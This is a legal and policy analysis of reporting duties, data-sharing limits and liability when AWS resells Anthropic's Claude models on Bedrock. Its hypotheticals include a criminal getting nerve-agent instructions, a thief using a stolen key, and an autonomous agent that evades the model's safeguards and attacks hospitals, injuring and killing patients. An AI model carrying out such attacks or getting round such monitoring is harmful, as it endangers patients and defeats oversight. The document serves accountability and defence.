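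Article 18 sets no deadline in hours or days, but a suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report, and the crime can be one that is only "likely to take place". If a customer in Berlin got nerve-agent instructions from Fable on Bedrock and AWS's reviewers read them, AWS would have to tell the German authorities even if nobody had been hurt, assuming Bedrock counts as a hosting service. California's SB 53 would not require anyone to report the same case. A provider that cannot tell which country is concerned can contact the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

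The DSA does not list the crimes it covers, but its explanatory text gives human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples. The BKA's reporting portal adds hate crime, violence and a catch-all category. The BKA leaves the provider to judge each case by its content. A campaign to steal money from pensioners would probably not qualify. Locking a hospital's records could qualify, because patients may die without them, but AWS would have to suspect that the target was a hospital.

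The European Commission told hosting companies in its *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* that the article "remains open for interpretation" on which crimes count and what information a provider must send. The consultation ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the Commission published the responses in March 2026 in its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation*.

It is debatable whether Bedrock is a hosting service. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. AWS's ordinary file storage clearly qualifies. But Bedrock stores nothing for many models, and it stores Fable traffic for AWS's own safety checks, with customers accepting that storage as a condition of using the model. AWS could argue that customers did not request this storage and did not provide the model's answers. A prosecutor could reply that the customer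 chose a setting that allows storage, and that Article 18 is meant for companies that read evidence of a planned murder.

With EFS, records sit in the customer's own storage account, so they look much more like hosted information. But the customer holds the encryption keys, so AWS would rarely become aware of what the records contain, which makes reporting harder. The DSA does not require hosting companies to monitor everything they store.

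A report to the BKA should at least describe the facts and their timing, identify the account and give its network address if available. A provider that has already reported a case to NCMEC can just send the NCMEC report number. Article 18 does not require the provider to send a copy to the model's developer or the AI Office, so the police could have the full details of an attack made with Claude before Anthropic hears of it.

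### Break-ins and outages

Cloud companies also have duties under NIS2 (European Union, 2022), an EU cybersecurity directive that each member state puts into its own law. After becoming aware of a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. The company sends these reports to the country's cybersecurity response team or another authority. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead and the final one within a month of dealing with the incident, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman.

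ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or damage to others.

NIS2 would not require AWS to report a customer who opens an account and asks Claude for a ransom letter, however much harm the letter did, because the request does not compromise Bedrock, which is working as AWS intended. If an intruder copied Claude's weights from AWS's servers, however, AWS would probably have to warn a European authority within a day, assuming the incident was significant and affected AWS's European operations.

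The extortionist's victim might have to report as well, since NIS2 covers many healthcare providers. A hospital could tell the authority when the attack began and which files the intruder took, but would have no reason to know that the intruder had used Claude. AWS might know this but have no duty under NIS2 to report it.

The GDPR adds a duty to tell the customer. AWS is normally the "processor" of personal data in prompts, and the customer is the "controller" because it decides what the data is for. A processor that becomes aware of a personal-data breach must notify the controller "without undue delay". The controller must normally tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

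A personal-data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. Misuse of a model is not a breach by itself, but a stolen login can lead to one. If a thief used the software company's account to open stored conversations containing its clients' names, that would be a breach, and whichever company was acting as processor would have to tell the software company once it knew. If the thief could only send new prompts and saw no existing data, there might be no breach to report.

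The duty to notify customers does little when the customer is the criminal. The extortionist stole the patient records from the hospital before asking Claude to sort them, so the breach happened at the hospital. AWS has no relationship with the hospital in this matter, and the only customer it could notify is the extortionist.

### The unfinished US rule on cyber incidents

In 2022 the US passed a law like NIS2, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but its reporting duties were not yet in force by mid-November 2026. Companies in important sectors will have to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, after missing a September target, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting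 Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the rule is likely to take effect in early 2027.

CISA's proposed rule, from April 2024, would give a company 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The sectors include healthcare and information technology, so the rule would probably cover a large hospital and AWS. Many businesses complained that the rule was too broad and overlapped with existing rules, and CISA was considering changes.

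Here too, a company has to report only attacks on its own systems. An incident counts only if it actually jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". A hospital would have to report the extortionist's attack, and would have a day to report any ransom it paid, but AWS would not have to report that he had planned the attack with a model on Bedrock.

A break-in at AWS could also require many of its customers to report. The proposed rule covers unauthorised access to a company's systems or private data that results from a compromise of its cloud provider, according to Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations*. If an intruder got into Bedrock and read the stored Fable traffic of 500 covered companies, each of them might have to report the break-in, and they would depend on AWS to tell them about it.

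CISA already accepts voluntary reports. On 9 November, it introduced a more detailed form with standard terms for attackers' techniques, to help it connect incidents that look unrelated. Reports from several hospitals might reveal that the same attacker targeted them all. If AWS had closed the attacker's account, it could volunteer what it knew, but would first have to consider the privacy laws.

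The table shows how these duties apply to a cloud company, with CIRCIA as CISA proposed it.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who must hear | Does it cover a customer's misuse of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement | As soon as reasonably possible | NCMEC | Yes, for those crimes |
| DSA, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Promptly | Police or judicial authorities | Yes, if the service counts as hosting |
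| NIS2 | Significant incident affecting data or services | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month after the notification | National response team or authority | Not unless it also compromises the service |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data | Without undue delay | The customer | Only if it involves a breach, as some stolen logins do |
| CIRCIA (not in force) | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment by the company | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Not unless it also compromises the company's systems |

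### What US law lets AWS tell Anthropic

None of these laws requires AWS to warn Anthropic about a dangerous customer. If AWS chose to, it would have to consider the Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986. The Act generally forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, whether to private companies or to the government.

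The Act has several exceptions. A company may report child sexual abuse to NCMEC. It may disclose contents with the consent of the sender or a recipient, or of the subscriber if the company is acting as a remote computing service. An emergency exception applies when a company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

But the emergency exception allows disclosure only to a government body. If AWS's reviewers found the nerve-agent conversation, the exception would let them send it to the FBI but not to Anthropic, which could check whether the man had other accounts and repair the safeguard he had bypassed. AWS might rely on another exception, which covers disclosures necessary to provide its service or protect its rights or property. That argument is plausible for reporting a flaw in a model that AWS sells, but weaker for reporting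 a crime against a stranger.

The Act is much less strict about account records, which a company may give to another private company without consent as long as they don't reveal the contents of communications. AWS could tell Anthropic that it had closed a named customer's account on 4 March. Adding that the customer had asked about nerve agents would be riskier, because "contents" includes information about what a message means. The Act gives AWS a good reason not to send Anthropic prompts, but it doesn't explain why AWS would withhold a short notice with a name and a date.

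### Does the Act cover prompts?

Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computers, and its definitions fit AI models only roughly. A company that processes the text of prompts customers send over a network comes close to the definition of a remote computing service. A company that files reports with NCMEC as a provider would also struggle to claim it is neither kind of service, because section 2258A uses the same two categories.

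One argument against applying the Act is that the company running the model is the recipient of the prompt, and the recipient of a message may generally show it to others. In 2005, a federal court in New York rejected a claim under the Act against JetBlue, which had shared passengers' data, holding that taking bookings through a website did not turn an airline into a communication service. The comparison with JetBlue is stronger for a consumer chatting with Claude on Anthropic's website than for Bedrock, where AWS sells computing to the public.

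The Act also might not protect data that a customer has allowed the company to review for safety. It protects data held by a remote computing service only if the company holds it solely for storage or processing and has no permission to access the contents for other purposes, and safety review might count as another purpose. In 2024, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Meta and Snap, which use customers' content for their own business, but the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

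If that reasoning applied to Bedrock, Fable customers, who must accept review, might have less protection than Opus 4.8 customers. That would be strange, because a bank that agreed to safety checks by AWS would probably not expect to lose its legal protection against disclosure to everyone else. Until courts settle the question for AI services, a cautious cloud company will probably assume that the Act covers prompts and ask for consent.

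### The GDPR requires instructions

In Europe, a processor may normally use personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. It also needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another processor. If AWS sent Anthropic a prompt containing patients' names without the customer's documented instruction, a regulator could treat AWS as a controller for that disclosure. AWS would then need its own legal basis for it. Preventing a serious crime might provide one, but AWS would have to weigh that against the interests of the people named.

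A legal duty such as the one in Article 18 gives AWS a basis for telling the police, but not for telling Anthropic. The American distinction between contents and account records is also less useful here, because an individual customer's name and email address are personal data. A notice that gave only a company's name, the date and the type of misuse would raise fewer problems.

### Why contracts ask for consent

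These rules explain some of the unusual clauses in the cloud contracts. The instruction in Google's Addendum is the permission a processor needs under the GDPR, and Anthropic's terms for Covered Models call for something similar. An administrator who chose "provider_data_share" on Bedrock gave AWS some evidence of consent under both American and European law.

The permission covers only what the customer agreed to, and "aws_review" allows only AWS's own review. AWS therefore gave up a clear permission to send Anthropic a dangerous conversation when it took over the review. Some customers still use the old setting, but AWS would take a risk by relying on their consent after telling them that it no longer shares anything.

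When a login is stolen, the account owner's consent is what matters for a remote computing service. The software company could therefore let Anthropic or a cloud company share the extortionist's prompts without asking him, and as the victim it would probably want to. The extortionist would also have validly consented to sharing from his own two Bedrock accounts if he had accepted a sharing clause when he opened them.

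However, a business cannot give every kind of consent on behalf of the people whose data it handles. If a hospital puts patient records into Claude, its agreement with AWS may satisfy the Stored Communications Act. But under the GDPR, the hospital still needs its own legal basis for sending those records to Anthropic, and it normally has to inform patients of who may receive them.

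## Who is liable if neither company catches the misuse?

Suppose the extortionist's requests to Fable pass through Bedrock without anyone noticing, and he locks the hospital's records. A regulator may ask who should have reported the attack, and the hospital and its patients will ask who must compensate them. Whoever pays will try to pass the cost on to AWS, Anthropic or the customer whose account the extortionist used.

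The hospital's compensation depends on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and in the EU also on product liability. The reporting laws cover only what companies owe the regulator, and any fine goes to the government. A missed report would not help the hospital's claim for damages much, because the AI laws mostly require reports after the harm has happened. The hospital would have to show that an earlier report would have prevented some of its losses.

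### The contracts put most of the risk on the customer

AWS's customer agreement of June 2026 makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, even if they did not authorise it, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and its terms for Claude on Bedrock make the customer responsible without that exception. AWS's service terms of May 2026 also require customers to make sure that their use of AI on AWS is lawful, including their use of other developers' models.

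An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal bills and damages. AI companies offer customers indemnities mainly for intellectual property claims. Anthropic will defend a customer if someone claims that Claude's training data or outputs infringed their rights. OpenAI makes a similar promise to its API customers. AWS covers the outputs of listed AI services, including its own Nova models, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. None of these promises would help a customer that the hospital sued over a ransom letter, because the letter doesn't infringe anyone's copyright.

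Customers give wider indemnities. The table compares two sets of general terms with the terms for Mistral's models, which AWS itself sells on Bedrock.

| | AWS | Anthropic | Mistral models on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the company covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for the company | Any use of the services, including all activity under the account | The customer's or its users' inputs, and their breaches of policy | Breaches of the terms, the customer's application and its modified models |
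| Cap on the company's other liability to the customer | 12 months' payments for the service involved | 12 months' fees | Four months' payments or €10,000, whichever is lower; less for open-source models |
| Does a cap limit the customer's indemnity? | No | No | No |

OpenAI also limits its liability to 12 months of the customer's spending, according to ConductAtlas. Google's and Microsoft's standard cloud agreements have in recent years also set caps based on a year's fees, and their AI indemnities mainly cover intellectual property. Large customers often negotiate better terms.

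The companies also reserve broad rights to suspend customers. AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or could expose a third party to liability. Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension. These clauses would make it hard for either company to argue in court that it could not have stopped a customer, though they do not oblige either company to act.

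### A stolen key, claim by claim

Suppose the software company from the earlier example pays $60,000 a year to use Claude on Bedrock. This time the extortionist steals the company's AWS key and uses Fable to plan an attack that costs the hospital $12 million and seriously injures a patient. His usage adds $40,000 to the software company's bill.

The hospital has a strong claim against the extortionist, who probably cannot pay. It could sue the software company for carelessness if, say, an employee had posted the key on a public website. It could also sue AWS and Anthropic. The hospital never agreed to any of the contracts, so their caps and disclaimers do not limit what it can claim.

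If a court ordered AWS to pay the hospital $3 million, AWS could ask the software company to reimburse it. The indemnity covers third-party claims over activity under the customer's account, and the usual liability cap does not apply. The software company could therefore owe 50 times its annual spending on Claude, even though it was a victim of the crime. It could reply that AWS's own breach let the thief in. It could also argue that the indemnity does not cover AWS's own negligence, since many US courts require clear wording before making one party pay for another's negligence.

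Anthropic would have more trouble recovering a judgment from the software company. The company's indemnity covers claims related to inputs from the company or its "Users", and to their misuse of the service. Users are the people to whom the company offers its own products, a definition that does not obviously include a thief. Anthropic could point to the separate clause that makes the company responsible for all account activity, but that clause contains no provision for paying Anthropic's legal costs. The indemnity also does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

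Anthropic might try to use AWS's indemnity instead, which also protects AWS's "licensors". It is unclear whether Anthropic counts as a licensor on Bedrock, because it sells Claude to customers there itself.

The software company would have little chance of recovering its own losses. It owes AWS the $40,000 unless AWS makes an exception or caused the theft through its own breach. Even if AWS was at fault, AWS would normally be liable for no more than $60,000, and not for lost profits.

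AWS and Anthropic may also have claims against each other, which their unpublished contract probably covers. If it does not, a defendant that has paid more than its share can, in many states, recover the excess from another party that was also at fault.

### Negligence: did either company owe the hospital a duty?

To win a negligence claim in the US, the hospital must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused its loss. The details vary by state. Duty is probably the hardest of these to show, because people generally do not have to protect strangers from someone else's crime.

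There are exceptions, including when the defendant's own conduct created the danger and when the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

A plaintiff could more easily argue that Anthropic created the danger than that AWS did, because Anthropic trained Claude, designed its safeguards and decided to release it. Anthropic would answer that it sold a general-purpose tool for lawful use. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe a duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers' connection to the shootings was too remote. Anthropic has more control over a model than a gun maker has over a gun it has sold, but it has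 much less control on Bedrock, where it cannot see the requests.

AWS did not design Claude, and it could compare itself to a phone company whose customer plans a robbery by phone. But AWS runs the software that generates each answer, and for Fable it also reviews flagged traffic. In many states, a company that takes on a safety task for someone else can be liable to outsiders if it does the task carelessly and the other party was relying on it. Anthropic required human review on Bedrock, and AWS's reviewers later replaced Anthropic's. If AWS's reviewers ignored an obvious attack plan, the hospital could argue that Anthropic had relied on them to catch it. This argument would not work for Claude Opus 4.8, because AWS does not review that model's traffic.

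### Foreseeability and the criminal's own choice

Courts usually limit liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen. Both companies could foresee this attack in general terms. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals using stolen keys for extortion, and AWS describes stolen Bedrock access in its catalogue of attack techniques. But a court may want a more specific warning about this account or this kind of victim.

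Such warnings may have existed. Under Anthropic's September 2024 terms for Bedrock, AWS notified Anthropic "if harmful content is submitted", but did not share the text itself (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic had removed this passage from the terms by August 2025. If AWS still sends these notifications, a victim's lawyers would want to know whether Anthropic received one about the stolen key and what it did next.

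Both companies would also argue that the extortionist's decision to attack broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. Courts once accepted this defence readily, but many now reject it if the risk of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar attacks a tenant. Anthropic trains Fable to refuse dangerous hacking requests because criminals might make them, and AWS monitors Bedrock for similar reasons. So if either company had a duty and neglected it, the crime alone would be a weak defence.

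The hospital must still prove that Claude made a difference, but the extortionist could probably have got everything he asked for elsewhere. A victim of the nerve-agent attack would have a stronger case if Fable gave the attacker knowledge he could not easily have found. The prompts and outputs are the evidence in both cases.

The patient also has a better claim than the hospital in one respect, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, but not for physical injury.

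AWS could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. AWS could argue that the customer wrote the prompts and Anthropic's model produced the answers. A court might respond that AWS helped produce the answers by running the model. Anthropic would find the defence harder to use, because its own model wrote the text.

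On these facts, the hospital would probably lose against both companies, because the requests looked ordinary. A claim against AWS would be much stronger if a reviewer had read an explicit plan to attack the hospital and left the account open.

### Should the ability to monitor create a duty?

The argument for giving AWS a duty is that it can see a danger nobody else can. The hospital doesn't know that a stranger is asking Claude for help, and the software company may not know that the stranger has its key. AWS can check the text and close the account in minutes. If it had to pay damages for careless monitoring, it would have more reason to monitor well.

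A legal duty to warn might also help AWS warn people. In its customer agreement, AWS promises not to disclose customers' content to a government or anyone else unless necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. A warning required by law would not break that promise, although the Stored Communications Act might still prevent AWS from sharing the content itself.

The main argument against a duty is that it could penalise companies for reviewing traffic. If AWS faced lawsuits over Fable traffic, which it reviews, but not over Opus 4.8 traffic, which it never stores, it would have a reason to review less. A New York court created a similar incentive in 1995 when it treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened what users posted. An earlier court had ruled in favour of CompuServe, which did not screen posts. Congress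 passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to remove this penalty for screening.

This objection is much weaker against a duty that applies whether or not a company already monitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry them. A court could similarly ask what checks a reasonable company would run on a model as capable as Fable. If it did, AWS could not avoid liability by storing nothing.

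But a general duty to monitor would have drawbacks too. Customers with good reasons for zero data retention might lose it, and AWS might suspend honest security researchers to protect itself. Judges may prefer to leave the question to legislatures, because it involves how much private text companies should read.

### One ruling and two legislative proposals

One US ruling involved a company in a position similar to the reseller's. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot app. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology and cloud computing for the app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability and other claims against both companies go ahead.

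The ruling suggests that a company behind someone else's AI product cannot always get a lawsuit dismissed at the start. But the judge only had to decide whether the allegations could support a claim. The mother also alleged that Google had helped to develop the technology, which goes well beyond hosting a finished model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never went to trial.

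California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault, so AWS and Anthropic could still blame each other.

The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. A company that deploys another developer's system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill as introduced would put most of the risk on Anthropic rather than on a reseller that hosts Claude unchanged.

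### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Fable 5 and 5.1 came out before then, so the 1985 directive may still govern them. For physical goods, the date each item was first sold usually determines which EU rules apply. A hosted model has no separate items, so it is unclear which rules would protect someone injured in 2027 through a model released in 2026. A version substantially modified after 9 December 2026 would fall under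 the new directive.

Software is a product under the directive, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. Claude should therefore qualify, with Anthropic as its manufacturer. Information by itself is not a product, so a company might argue that a harmful answer from Claude is only information. The injured person would say that the defect is in the software that produced it.

The directive covers deaths, physical injuries and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, but not property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. The injured patient could therefore claim under it, but the hospital could not use it to recover its ransom payment or lost income. Patients whose only harm was the extortionist leaking their records could not use it either, though they might have a claim under privacy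 law.

### Is a model defective if a criminal misuses it?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introductory text says this includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration, but it also refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Deliberate extortion does not fit that description well, and a model is not necessarily defective because it wrote a good letter for a criminal.

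The patient would do better to focus on the safeguards. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. If the extortionist used a known jailbreak that Anthropic had not fixed, the patient could argue that Claude was defective. If a court agreed, the extortionist's crime would not reduce Anthropic's liability, because the directive does not let a company pay less when a third party also contributed to the harm.

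### What the directive makes of a reseller

The directive defines a component as anything integrated into a product or connected with it. This includes a "related service", meaning a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. Claude cannot answer a Bedrock customer unless AWS runs it, so hosting might count as a related service. AWS's classifiers might count as a component too.

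If AWS's classifier were defective and made Claude unsafe, the patient might be able to sue AWS as the component's manufacturer. Anthropic could also be liable, even though it could not see the traffic, because a manufacturer is responsible for defective components it allowed another company to add. However, the directive does not mention AI hosting and generally excludes services, so AWS could argue that Bedrock is an ordinary computing service.

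A company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as the manufacturer. If AWS sold Claude as "Amazon Writer", it would become a manufacturer under this directive, though probably not a provider under the AI Act.

When the manufacturer is based outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the importer, the company that first brings the product to the EU market. For Claude on Bedrock, the importer may be Anthropic's Irish company, which contracts with European customers. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models itself, so it could be the importer of any Qwen model that was not already on the EU market.

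| What AWS does | AWS's likely role | When AWS could be liable for a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts Claude under Anthropic's name | Distributor, and possibly manufacturer of a component | If it does not identify a responsible EU company or its own supplier within a month of a request, or if its component caused the defect |
| Is the first to sell a Chinese developer's model in the EU | Importer | If the model is defective |
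| Sells Claude as "Amazon Writer" | Manufacturer | If the model is defective |
| Substantially modifies a model without the developer's consent and sells it | Manufacturer of the modified model | If the modified model is defective, unless the defect is in an unaffected part |

If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract but cannot limit what they owe the patient. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and insurance for this reason, and to work out which role they play in the supply chain.

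### Evidence that the victim cannot get

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court must also make it easier to prove a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or effect is likely.

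These rules help less when AWS has the evidence and the patient sues only Anthropic, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The patient might therefore sue AWS as well, partly to get its logs. Claimants normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but AWS keeps Fable traffic for only 30 days unless it has a reason to keep it longer.

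### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The hospital cannot use the product liability directive, so it has to rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault. Another EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped it. The European Commission proposed that directive in September 2022 to strengthen claimants' procedural protection in lawsuits outside contract law, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

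The proposal would not have created a new duty to monitor customers. The hospital would still have had to show that AWS or Anthropic was at fault, and the disclosure rule probably would not have covered a general chatbot.

In February 2025, the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reported that the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025. Without the directive, a hospital in Munich and one in Madrid could bring the same claim against AWS and get different results.

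## Where can a report be lost between the companies, and what would prevent it?

A lawsuit over a missed attack can take years, but a regulator should hear about the attack within days. That can happen only if the company with the duty to report finds out what happened. We can use a hypothetical attack to trace the information day by day.

A payroll company in Ohio uses Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock. On Tuesday 1 June 2027, a thief finds the company's AWS key on a public website. Two days later, he uses it to start an AI agent on Fable, tells the agent to break into hospitals and demand money, and leaves it to work alone. On Friday 4 June, a classifier flags some of the agent's requests.

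On Saturday, the agent shuts down the drug-dispensing systems of several hospitals in California and one in Munich, which all use the same supplier. It also permanently destroys treatment records. Sixty patients in California suffer serious injuries, and two in Munich die. The agent sends its ransom demand and stops.

The attack counts as a critical safety incident in California only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people and the agent acted without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic could argue that the thief oversaw the agent by choosing the targets, but the thief did nothing else, so the attack probably qualifies. In the EU, the permanent loss of a hospital's records probably counts as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Code of Practice, Anthropic then has two days to report the attack once it knows that Claude was involved.

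The hospitals know immediately that someone has attacked them, but they don't know that the agent was running on Claude. The hospital in Munich probably has to warn a German authority within 24 hours.

### The same attack with three different reviewers

AWS currently reviews flagged Fable requests on Bedrock. Under the June 2026 arrangement, Anthropic had access to them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the payroll company would review them itself if it qualified. The table shows the course of the attack under each arrangement.

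| Date in 2027 | AWS reviews | Anthropic reviews | The payroll company reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Software flags requests, but nobody reads them | Software flags requests, but nobody reads them | Software alerts the company, but nobody opens the alert |
| 5 June | The hospitals know about the attack, but not about Claude | The same | The same |
| 7 June | An AWS reviewer connects the requests with the attack, and AWS closes the account | An Anthropic reviewer connects the requests with the attack | The company opens the alert and cancels the stolen key |
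| 8 June | The company reads AWS's email about the key | AWS closes the account at Anthropic's request | The company tells Anthropic about the theft, but does not know about the attack |
| 21 June | No change | No change | Investigators find the hospitals' names in the company's own logs, and it tells Anthropic |
| 6 July | The police call Anthropic | No change | No change |
| First EU report due | 8 July | 9 June | 23 June |
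| California report due | 21 July | 22 June | 6 July |

When AWS does the reviewing, someone at AWS understands the attack within two days, but the AI laws don't require AWS to tell Anthropic, the AI Office or California. Anthropic's terms require the payroll company to report that its key was stolen, but the company has forgotten that it accepted them. Even if it remembered, it could report only the theft, because AWS has not told it what the thief did.

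Anthropic's reports are therefore due 29 days later than they would be if its own staff had read the requests. They may also contain less information, because AWS was due to delete the last of the agent's requests by 5 July, the day before the police called. Unless AWS kept a copy for its own investigation, Anthropic may never find out how the agent got past Fable's safeguards.

When Anthropic does the review, both deadlines start on 7 June and Anthropic has the evidence. It still needs AWS to close the account, which takes another day. The agent has already stopped in this example, but that day would matter a great deal if the agent were still attacking hospitals.

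The payroll company knows better than anyone that its staff did not send the requests, so it can identify the theft as soon as it opens the alert. The company needs another two weeks to learn what the thief did, because the alert does not contain the text and the company's own logs are badly organised. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires the company to tell anyone about the attack.

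Some of these dates depend on debatable readings of the law:

- The table assumes that SB 53's deadline starts only when a person knows about the incident. If unread flags in Anthropic's system were enough, the period could start with the attack on 5 June, and the California report would be due on 20 June.
- A court might treat AWS as Anthropic's agent. AWS's knowledge would then count as Anthropic's, and the reports would be due on 9 and 22 June even though Anthropic had heard nothing.
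- The two-day EU deadline comes from the voluntary Code, not from the AI Act itself.
- The payroll company's message of 8 June probably does not start either deadline, because it mentions only a stolen key. But the attack is already in the news, and a regulator might ask why Anthropic didn't investigate what the thief had used Fable for.
- If Bedrock counts as a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act, AWS has to inform the German authorities promptly once its reviewer suspects a threat to life. If Anthropic does the reviewing, AWS may suspect nothing until Anthropic contacts it, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would be a hosting service itself.

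In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain an "accountability horizon", and they doubt that anyone can easily overcome it. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that.

The problem on Bedrock should be easier to solve because AWS and Anthropic are direct business partners, so Anthropic knows which company has the information it lacks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies in an AI supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Contracts and laws can change what companies keep confidential.

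### A contract that requires AWS to tell Anthropic

The simplest remedy is a clause requiring AWS to notify Anthropic within 24 hours after a reviewer confirms serious misuse. In the example, Anthropic would be notified on 8 June, and its reports would be due on 10 and 23 June. Anthropic already makes human review a condition of selling Fable on Bedrock, so it could presumably make notification a condition too.

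The notice could be short, giving the date, the model, the type of harm, what AWS had done and a case number both companies could use later. It would not need to include prompts or name the customer. AWS could also promise to keep the text until Anthropic and the authorities had decided whether they needed it. Without that promise, even a quick notice could lead to an investigation with no evidence.

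Many customers chose Bedrock because the developer could not see what they did there, and they may regard any notice to the developer as a breach of that privacy. Under the Stored Communications Act, even a phrase like "planning an attack on hospitals" might count as protected contents. AWS could address both problems by asking for consent. Customers already have to accept human review before they can use Fable, and AWS could add a sentence to that agreement permitting a notice without text or names. A bank that lets AWS read its flagged prompts would probably not refuse the model over the added sentence.

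In June 2026, AWS promised not to share prompts or outputs and, in the same passage, reserved the right to share classifier metrics, so it evidently thought the two were compatible.

Competition can also keep a report from being shared. AWS and Anthropic both sell Claude to businesses, and AWS has its own models. AWS may not want Anthropic to know which AWS customers are suspected of misuse, since Anthropic's sales staff could use the information. Leaving the customer's name out of the report solves most of this problem, but Anthropic would need the name to check whether the same person also had an Anthropic account. AWS could release names only to Anthropic's safety staff, and only in the most serious cases.

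Bargaining power may be a harder problem. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a company with many partners can dictate terms to those that depend on it. Anthropic could insist on a notification clause because AWS wants to sell Claude, but a small developer that needs Bedrock to reach customers might have to accept whatever terms AWS offers. Contracts would then cover the best-known models but miss others, though the missed models would mostly be ones that fall outside the reporting laws anyway.

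To let outsiders see that the clause existed, the companies could publish it without revealing prices or other commercial terms.

### Treating AWS's knowledge as Anthropic's

A legislature could treat a developer as knowing whatever its resellers know. Anthropic's reports would then be due on 9 and 22 June, whether or not AWS had told it anything.

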